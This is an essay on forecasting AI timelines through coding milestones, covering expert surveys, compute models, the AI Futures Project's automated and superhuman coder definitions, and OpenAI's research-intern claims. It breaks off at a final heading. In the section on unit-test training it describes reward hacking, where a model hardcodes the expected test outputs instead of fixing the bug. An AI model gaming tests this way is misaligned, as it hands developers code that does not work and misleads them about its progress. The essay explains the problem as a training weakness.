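# Forecasting AI timelines through coding milestones

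## Two ways to forecast AI: by general intelligence and by milestone

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. For most of the subject's history, forecasters tried to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do more or less anything a human mind can do. More recently, some have instead forecast milestones, which are defined levels of performance at a particular kind of work. These forecasters are most interested in programming. They ask when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company, and what would happen to AI research after that.

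In the older method, the forecaster first defines general intelligence, then either asks experts when machines will meet that definition or estimates how much computing power that will take and when that much will exist. Both steps cause problems, and choosing a definition causes more of them than people might expect.

### Asking experts

The polls go back at least to 1972, when Michie surveyed the audience of a lecture series in London. Most respondents thought roughly human-level machine intelligence was at least fifty years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

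Half a century later, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the largest survey of this kind in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. They asked about general ability in two ways. For "high-level machine intelligence", 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For "full automation of labor", 774 respondents estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it.

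The median for every task was 2047. For every occupation it was 2116. (The median here is the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.)

This result is strange because an occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to fill every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap, but they suggest some possible causes. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about those jobs may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have considered physical work or adoption, despite the instructions. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys in the series. In the first, described in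 *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), respondents put full automation of labor 122 years away.

Even when the definition is the same, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for years, while the other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight because they could not tell which is more accurate, so the headline figure of 2047 blends an answer near 2040 with one near 2057. They then fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls.

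The dates are also unstable over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date by which it could automate every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Such large shifts in one year make the dates unreliable as measurements. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents' expertise in AI research does not make them experts in forecasting.

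### Comparing computers with the brain

The other branch of the older approach relies on calculation rather than opinion. Forecasters estimate how much computation general intelligence requires, using the human brain as a guide, and work out when computers will provide that much. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a short history of the method. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010. By 1999 he had revised the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same reasoning around 2000, and each predicted AGI for the late 2020s.

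Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report changed the quantity. Modern AI systems acquire their abilities during training, a long and expensive computation that precedes any use, so Cotra asked how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. That raised a complication. Software improves as well as hardware, and a better training method gets the same result from fewer chips. Cotra therefore converted software progress into its equivalent in extra computing power. The result is effective compute:

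effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Effective compute is the computing power that someone using a fixed, older training method would need to match a new system. If a company triples the computing power it uses for training while its researchers find methods that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute grows ninefold. Cotra's median was 2050, but for a different target, "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

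Two later models also used the brain as a yardstick but added a feedback loop, since AI that does part of the work of AI research should make AGI arrive sooner. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, both divide research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to get from AI that can do 20% of those tasks to AI that can do them all. Davidson's original settings gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and software have since advanced faster than he assumed, and with newer data his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

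The AI Futures Project thinks this family of forecasts has held up surprisingly well, at least compared with what most people were saying at the time. That seems a fair assessment of Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts. Still, the whole calculation depends on the brain comparison, and Moravec used it to derive two dates thirty years apart.

### General-intelligence forecasts in late 2026

Almost all forecasts of general intelligence have moved earlier, but they have not converged. Some of the longest timelines come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answered in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI unusually precisely, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical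 tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, gave 2047.

Those years apply only if AGI arrives this century. Half of an 80% chance is 40%, so the experts' answers together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and their overall median must be somewhat later.

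Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. In autumn 2025, their estimate for Barnett's (2020) question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was October 2033. In 2026 it was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The site's median for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass an easier set of tests, was September 2027, about three years earlier than for the general system.

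The AI Futures Project gives the earliest dates. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They define this as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Most of this spread comes from disagreement about AI, not from differing definitions. The AI Futures Project requires more skill than the expert panel does (that of top experts rather than the 90th percentile), yet expects AI to reach it about two decades sooner. The panel's extra conditions (commercial release, a limit on cost, agreement among its members) might explain a few years of the difference. The panel also answered half a year earlier, before some of the evidence that influenced Lifland and colleagues. Sarma, Bhatt and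 colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They attribute some of the dispute to differing definitions, but note that people in the same organisations still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in its forecasting survey the year before gave a median date of 2030 for machines that beat humans at every cognitive task, 17 years earlier than the academics' date for a similar target. Some evidence favors the earlier forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-unsolved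 mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote in October. But short-range accuracy is a poor guide to long-range dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted what AI would achieve in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

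### Forecasting a milestone

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the term AGI, except as a loose label, and instead forecasts a series of milestones. Its work became widely known through the superhuman coder milestone, an AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, far faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. More recently, the group has preferred a weaker milestone, the automated coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

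Forecasters need a measure of AI's progress at the relevant work to estimate when it will reach a milestone of this kind. For coding, they usually use the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. The evaluation organisation METR has measured it for successive AI systems. Forecasters decide what time horizon would correspond to the milestone, then extend the trend to find the date when AI would reach it. The choice of threshold is largely guesswork. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo wonders whether a time horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years.

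The milestone approach differs less from the older approach than it appears to. The group's December 2025 model is still based on effective compute, and it uses the time horizon only to estimate how much of it an automated coder would need. Cotra used the human brain to make a similar estimate, and one of the model's builders remarked that a brain comparison could replace the time horizon in the new model. The advantage of the milestone approach is that it gives researchers a measure they can check against each new AI system.

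*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), introduced the superhuman coder to a wide public in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month and has two endings, one in which the race to build more powerful AI continues and one in which it slows. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Coding is central to the plot. According to the summary in *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, is one of the scenario's five authors.

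In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that 2027 had been their mode, or single most likely year, at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title for their central estimate. Kokotajlo's median for when AI research takes off was 2028, and other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning it moves faster than about four in five of the futures they considered plausible.

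A gap between mode and median is normal for forecasts of this sort, because AI cannot reach a milestone before today but might take decades to reach it. Statisticians call a distribution with such a long tail of later dates right-skewed. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, another of the five authors, published a right-skewed forecast for the full automation of coding. Lifland gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The median is five years after the start of this 80% interval and more than fifty years before its end.

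Lifland's forecast puts 40% of the probability between mid-2027 and mid-2032, or about 8% a year. It spreads the next 40% over more than half a century, at an average of less than 1% a year. The most likely single year, or mode, is therefore almost certainly before 2032, even though Lifland gave even odds that coding would still need humans by then. Readers given only the mode will think Lifland expects the milestone sooner than the full forecast implies, while the median alone leaves out a 10% chance that it takes at least sixty years.

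The case for building forecasts around coding depends on three claims. One is that researchers can define and measure programming ability well enough for people who disagree about AI in general to agree on whether an AI has reached the milestone. If researchers cannot do this, people will dispute the definition of a superhuman coder just as they dispute the definition of AGI.

It also has to be plausible that AI will take over programming before most other skilled work. Researchers' answers to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues were mixed on this. They gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to build an entire payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. But when asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, they named computing and mathematics occupations more often than those in any other category.

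The last claim is that automated coding would speed up AI research, and through it every later advance. This claim matters most, because if it is false, predicting when a superhuman coder will arrive helps us forecast little beyond the software industry. It is also the hardest to check in advance. AI researchers spend much of their time choosing experiments and waiting for the computing power to run them, and a company with unlimited programmers would still have to do both.

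## What counts as a superhuman coder, and how it differs from an automated coder

AI could reach one of the AI Futures Project's two coding milestones well before the other, even though they sound almost the same. A superhuman coder (SC) has to be as skilled as a company's best engineer, much faster, and cheap enough to run in large numbers. An automated coder (AC) only has to be useful enough that the company would rather keep it than its engineers.

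### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, gives the full definition of a superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, a company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers. Each copy must finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster, on average, than the company's best engineer. The AI must also be able to handle coding tasks in every area where the company's researchers have expertise.

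For example, a company with 200 research engineers would have to be able to run 6,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), each taking one hour to do a job that takes the company's best engineer 30 hours. Their raw output would equal that of 180,000 copies of the best engineer, though few projects could keep that many programmers busy.

The speed requirement refers to how long the AI takes to finish a task, not how fast it thinks or types. An AI that wrote code at a hundred times human speed would still fail the requirement if it spent most of its time correcting its own mistakes.

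The 5% limit matters because AI companies need their computing power for other things. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, describes a typical month in which a company puts most of its computing power into one large training run and divides the rest among teams running experiments. If coding agents used up the rest, no computing power would be left to test their code. *Takeoff Forecast* also counts all human researchers, not just research engineers, so its version of the definition requires more agents.

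Kokotajlo and Lifland divide research on AI software into experiment selection (coming up with ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (writing the code, then running and monitoring the experiment). A superhuman coder only needs to be good at implementation. In the future they consider most likely, elite human scientists would still decide what to investigate, and each would direct a large team of agents.

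Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, would at least match that of the median researcher at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would match the best human researchers or come very close. These are predictions about the first such system, and an AI with no research taste could still meet the definition of a superhuman coder.

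### The automated coder

The AI Futures Project made the automated coder the main coding milestone in its December 2025 model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a short definition, in which the company chooses between its engineers and its AI, and a more exact one. In the more exact definition, a present-day company replaces all its human coders with the AI, which runs on 5% of the company's computing power. The AI is an automated coder if the company's work then goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI.

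Both sides of this comparison are artificial, since a real company would use people and AI together. By the time the milestone arrives, such a company should be programming much faster than people or AI could alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI would be speeding up coding about 20-fold at that point, and the group's full model gave 32-fold in the median case.

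Those numbers seem too high for a milestone at which AI merely equals an unaided human staff. They are probably that high because AI will be far better than people at some coding tasks and barely adequate at others. An AI that can barely manage the hardest tasks will probably do the rest extremely quickly, and a company that still has engineers can give the hardest tasks to them.

The group did not explain the switch at length, but noted that the automated coder has "a weaker efficiency requirement" than the superhuman coder. There is a good case for the change. An AI that did all of a company's coding, but only ten times faster than the best engineer, would not be a superhuman coder, although most people would say that the company had automated its coding. The superhuman coder's threshold of 30 times faster is also arbitrary.

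The definition of a superhuman coder is much more demanding than that of an automated coder. A superhuman coder has to match a staff made up entirely of top engineers, each working 30 times faster and copied 30 times, while an automated coder has to match the staff the company actually has. Yet in August 2026 Eli Lifland called the superhuman coder only "somewhat stronger". That makes sense if AI quickly gets cheaper and faster. Lifland estimated in 2025 that going from human cost and speed to the thirtyfold standard would take about seven months at the 2024 rate of AI progress, with an 80% interval of one month to four years.

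### From coding to superintelligence

The remaining milestones extend the series from coding to AI research, and then to cognitive work in general.

In April 2025, "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) meant an AI that could do the best human AI researcher's job, with the same thirtyfold requirements for speed and numbers. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were describing it in terms of a choice a company would make, much like the automated coder. Roughly, a company has a SAR when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This comparison is demanding because the AI has to beat the best researchers in the world, not just the ones the company employs.

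A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is better than the top human researcher by twice the gap between the top researcher and the median one. The gap is a ratio, so doubling it means multiplying by that ratio twice. In August 2026, Lifland's median estimate was that a top researcher has about four times the research taste of a median researcher. By that estimate, a SIAR would have about 16 times the research taste of the top human and 64 times that of the median researcher.

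Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) has to match leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. In the December 2025 model, an AI meets this standard if, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs that exist in the United States today. It must be able to do any 10% of these jobs at the same time, but not necessarily all of them, with half the country's AI computing power.

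Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to exceed the best human in each of the same 95% of jobs by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. Professions differ in size and in how carefully they select people, which would make the gap wider in some than in others. To avoid this, the group defines the median professional as the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, were trained for that job.

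| Milestone | Standard the AI has to meet | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | A company's coding staff, working without AI | All the coding in AI research |
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The same staff, if every member were as good as the best, 30 times faster and copied 30 times | Top-level skill, high speed and low cost |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The best human AI researchers | Choosing experiments and interpreting results |
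| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median | A wide lead over people in AI research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Breadth beyond AI research |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional | A wide lead over people at virtually all cognitive tasks |

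AI may reach several of these milestones at once or in a different order. For example, a system could become superintelligent at AI research before or after it surpasses top lawyers and doctors at their own work.

### Hard cases

If AI writes 90% of a company's code and the company still employs all its engineers, we can infer little about either coding milestone. The other 10% may be the hardest part, and the AI may be writing code that nobody would have paid a person to write. One commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* passed on another researcher's estimate that AI was writing more than 70% of the code at Anthropic in October 2025, but most of that code was thought to be of low value. Keeping the engineers isn't informative either, because even a company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI will normally keep both if it doesn't have to choose.

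OpenAI put a similar hypothetical choice to 101 of its own staff. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the most advanced agents. Agents would qualify as an automated coder only if a team of software engineers would trade 100%. The remaining 60 percentage points will probably be harder to gain than the first 40, because a team would give up its least useful members first and the people who keep the agents on track last.

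An AI's cost can also determine which definition it meets. An AI that matches the best engineer at ten times the cost is not a superhuman coder, because no company could run enough copies on 5% of its computing power. It might still be an automated coder at a company that spends enough on computing power. If a company spends $500 million a year on engineers, replacing them like for like with this AI would cost $5 billion. That fits within the 5% limit if the company spends $100 billion a year on computing power, but not if it spends $20 billion. So far, though, AI has usually been cheaper than people for tasks it can do. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 that it was perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper, on average, on the tasks METR used to measure time horizons.

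An AI that codes perfectly to specification but cannot decide what to build is not a superhuman AI researcher. It may still be a superhuman coder, depending on how much of the deciding it leaves to people. It qualifies if it only needs a scientist to choose the experiment. If someone has to specify every function and write every test in advance, it does not, because Lifland and Jurkovic expected a superhuman coder to be able to work from "only a vague high-level description" of a project.

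Much real engineering falls between those two extremes. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that research consists of loops within loops, down to a programmer thinking of a new feature, drafting it and checking whether it works. Even the smallest loop involves deciding what to build, so two people could agree on what an AI had done and still disagree about whether the decisions it left to humans were coding or research.

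Finally, AI might take over everything today's engineers do while creating new kinds of engineering work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people could spend more time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. Under the December 2025 definition, this AI is an automated coder, because the definition compares it with a present-day company and the work that company does now.

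The answer is less obvious under the short definition, because a company making the choice later would also have to consider the new work. But most of the checking would disappear if the company stopped using AI. The company would therefore be comparing AI with no engineers to check it against engineers writing code by hand again. If the unchecked AI would get more done, it is an automated coder, even if the company's engineers are busier than ever.

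### Milestones of skill, substitution and speed

Some of these difficulties arise because the definitions combine different kinds of milestone. AI reaches a skill milestone when it performs at a given level, such as that of the best engineer. It reaches a substitution milestone when a company would do better with AI alone than with people alone. Speed milestones concern how fast work gets done, either on particular tasks or in AI development as a whole, as in Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The automated coder is a substitution milestone, while the superhuman coder requires both skill and speed within a fixed budget.

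Outsiders can observe skill soonest. Anyone with access to a model can give it tasks and compare the results with those of skilled people, though only the developer can usually do this before release. In 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the delay between a company's internal models and its public ones at a little over a month, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. Chan and colleagues treat such tests as leading indicators, meaning they show whether AI could automate research before anyone knows whether it has.

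However, the choice of tasks can change the answer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Testing only the training-run checks would make the agents look much closer to a superhuman coder than they are.

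Only the company is in a good position to judge whether AI can substitute for its coders, and even its managers may be unsure, because they never have to choose between the two. They would also have to decide who counts as a coder once researchers direct agents instead of writing code. OpenAI's figures on agent use count everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

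Outsiders can look for indirect signs. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how many researchers a company has, how they spend their time, what the company uses its computing power for, and how it splits its research budget between capital and labour. Companies could record most of this fairly easily. Independent groups could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources, while governments could collect the more sensitive figures in confidence. All of these signs could appear late. A company might still be hiring engineers after reaching the automated coder milestone, because engineers and AI together get more done than AI alone.

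It is fairly easy to time how fast AI completes individual tasks. Measuring how much AI has sped up a company's research as a whole is much harder, because it requires estimating how far the company would have got without AI. METR published such an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. According to The Rundown AI, the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public may therefore learn about a speed milestone some time after a company has passed it, and only as an estimate.

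### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI has set its own milestones for research as a whole, not just coding. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI that could do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the 2028 system a "legitimate AI researcher". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean AI that can carry out entire research projects by itself.

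On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the intern goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a skill milestone that covers more kinds of work than the superhuman coder but sets a much lower standard.

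The definition has no minimum success rate, so it is hard to say what OpenAI has achieved. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to The Rundown AI, newer figures that OpenAI published in November show that by October agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, although some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. An intern who finished about a third of their day-long assignments unaided would need a lot of supervision, which OpenAI's definition allows.

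By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

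Some evidence suggests that agents are starting to contribute ideas. In interviews described in the November report, OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas sampled from work on GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

OpenAI has kept its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher and says it is making strong progress. In September it described the goal as a system that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would make human researchers unnecessary, so OpenAI could meet its 2028 goal and still be some way from a SAR.

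## Why programming might be automated before other work

A coding milestone is most useful to forecasters if AI reaches that milestone well before it can do most other skilled work. If AI mastered programming and law in the same year, forecasters would gain little by predicting the coding milestone instead of general intelligence.

People who expect programming to be automated first point out that computers can check code automatically, which makes it easier to train AI to write it. The work is also digital, and there is a great deal of existing code to learn from. Customers will pay for coding tools, and AI companies want the same tools for their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons for thinking that companies may automate AI research before most other work. Its co-authors include Jakub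 Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate AI research.

### Computers can check code

Programmers routinely write unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code on a known input and check the output. A test for a sorting function might give it the numbers 3, 1 and 2 and check that it returns 1, 2 and 3. AI developers can use such tests as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A simple training loop for fixing bugs works like this:

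1. The developer finds a bug that a human programmer has already fixed, restores the code to its broken state, and sets aside tests that only the fixed code passes.
2. The model receives the broken code and the bug report, but not the tests. It makes, say, eight separate attempts, which differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.
3. A program runs the tests on each attempt. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
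4. The training software subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure scores −0.25.
5. The software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that the steps in the successful attempts become slightly more likely and the steps in the failures slightly less likely.
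6. The loop starts again with another bug.

In symbols, where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and r̄ is the average reward:

change in parameters ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log p(attempt i)

Here p is the probability the model gave to an attempt, and ∇ log p is the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest.

Nobody has to read any code while this loop runs, so a company can repeat it for thousands of bugs. To train a model to write good legal briefs, the company would have to pay lawyers to grade them, or train another model to imitate the lawyers' grades. Chan, Winter and colleagues credit fast, verifiable feedback for much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. They think progress in fields such as biology might depend more on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

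Scores on coding tests have risen fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench, a standard software engineering test in which a model gets a real codebase and a real bug report and has to write a fix that passes the project's own tests. Scores went from low single digits to near the maximum in about two years, according to the version of the essay republished by the Chinese site 53AI.

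However, tests only cover behaviour that somebody thought to check, and code can pass all of them while being insecure or too tangled to change safely. The training loop also rewards every way of passing, including ways the developer never intended. A model that guesses which inputs the tests will use and writes the expected answers into the code gets the same reward as one that fixes the bug. This is called reward hacking, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues list it among the reasons why AI might make more errors than people. Developers can have a second model review the code, but that brings back the subjective grading that the tests were supposed to replace.

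The loop has another weakness, which gets worse as tasks get longer. If all eight attempts fail, the average reward is zero, so every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing. Even when some attempts succeed, the reward doesn't show which of several hundred steps led to success. A model that never finishes a month-long project can't learn to finish one this way unless someone divides the project into smaller pieces, each with its own tests.

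The AI Futures Project and FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own, later dates to the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, disagreed most about how long AI would take to learn to work without feedback. Both estimated the time between an AI that could do large projects with clear instructions and unit tests and one that could do them with only a vague description and no tests. FutureSearch estimated 18.3 months and the AI Futures forecasters estimated 4.5, as FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz explained in 2025. He found it hard to imagine developers teaching an AI to do a six-month task in much less than six months, if people need that long to produce examples or check the results.

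That argument is weaker if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones, because then developers don't have to train models on six-month tasks. The AI Futures forecasters expected a good deal of carry-over. But in a passage that Schwarz quotes, they admitted that progress on easily graded tasks had affected real work less than they would have expected.

Some of this progress has since carried over to messier work. Troubleshooting a company's research systems seldom comes with a ready-made test, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that, according to staff, its agents excelled at it. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall during the year, and one stopped holding them. However, Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours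 or days.

### The work is digital and examples are plentiful

A coding agent can read and change a program's files, run it and see what happens, without a robot or a laboratory. This helps explain why AI might automate programming before plumbing or surgery, but not why it would automate programming before accounting or translation, which are also mostly digital.

Programmers also leave unusually good records of their work. Many projects keep a history of every change, often linked to the bug report that prompted it and the tests that confirmed it. AI developers can turn this history into training tasks with little extra work. Such records should become more valuable if other data runs short. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress.

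AI companies also know programming better than any other work, because their own staff do it. If an agent writes a bad training script, the researcher who asked for it will probably notice within hours and may know how to prevent the same mistake in the next model. A company building an AI accountant would have to hire accountants to identify the AI's mistakes.

Google trains models on its internal code, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which draws on reporting by The Information. That code looks very different from the public code that developers normally use to train coding agents. Google can't release these models, but it can use them to speed up its own development and to help build the models it does release.

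The need for such models also suggests that training on public code has limits. If an agent trained on public code did equally well on Google's code, there would be less reason to build a separate one.

Very large code changes pose a similar problem because there are far fewer examples of them than of small ones. Schwarz considers changing 20,000 lines in a 500,000-line codebase a different kind of task from making a small change, and thinks it may require artificial training examples that don't exist yet. FutureSearch therefore allowed 11 months for AI to get from day-long coding tasks to changes of that size. The AI Futures forecasters, who treated the number of lines an AI can handle as another quantity that doubles at regular intervals, allowed three months.

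### Coding tools sell

Customers have paid for much of the work of improving coding tools, which companies would otherwise have to fund from their research budgets. In March 2025, according to Sacra's *OpenAI Redirects GPUs Toward Codex*, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses that used its models through its API, and many of them were selling coding products.

Anthropic had released an early version of its own coding agent, Claude Code, the month before, and opened it to the general public in May. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimated the product's revenue that July. Later figures come from InterCapital and from Anthropic's own announcement in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates revenue for two rival products, OpenAI's Codex and the AI code editor Cursor.

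| Product | Date | Annualised revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | July 2025 | $400 million | Sacra |
| Claude Code | November 2025 | $1 billion | InterCapital |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | Anthropic |
| Cursor | Early 2026 | $2 billion | Sacra |
| Codex | January 2026 | $1 billion | Sacra |

Annualised revenue is roughly what a product would earn in a year if sales stayed at their current level, so it can look impressive after one or two good months, but Claude Code's grew more than sixfold in seven months. Codex was growing too, with 2 million weekly users in March 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI pivots to enterprise and coding, declares war on 'side quests'* (2026).

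Anthropic's customers paid much less for other office work. The company's prospectus for its stock market listing shows that enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month each on average, as Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports. Revenue on this scale gives every large AI company a reason to improve its coding models, whatever it believes about automated research. (Some forecasters also use revenue as an input to their models.)

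But a coding agent that sells well won't necessarily be able to automate AI research. Most customers want help with ordinary business software, and they employ programmers who can correct the agent. A company could make a lot of money from a tool that does 90% of this work, and might earn little more by perfecting the difficult parts that matter only to AI researchers. Serving customers also takes computing power that the company could otherwise use for research.

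### AI companies want to speed up their own research

AI companies say openly that they want to automate AI research. OpenAI's planned automated researcher would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", according to Chan, Padarath and colleagues. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company tells investors that self-improving AI is the core of its business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it.

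Companies have reasons to exaggerate goals like these, especially before selling shares. Their spending on agents for their own staff is better evidence. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the top 10% used more than $7,000. Over an eight-hour day, $600 is $75 an hour, which is as much as one of Anthropic's non-coding enterprise users typically pays for in a month. OpenAI's real costs are probably lower than these retail prices, but it could have used the computing power for customers or experiments instead.

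Agent use has continued to rise. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 5.7 workdays per workday of human labour, up from 3.1 in August. It also cites an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. As a company automates more, people account for a larger share of its remaining delays, which gives it a reason to automate their work too.

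### Whether consumer products come first

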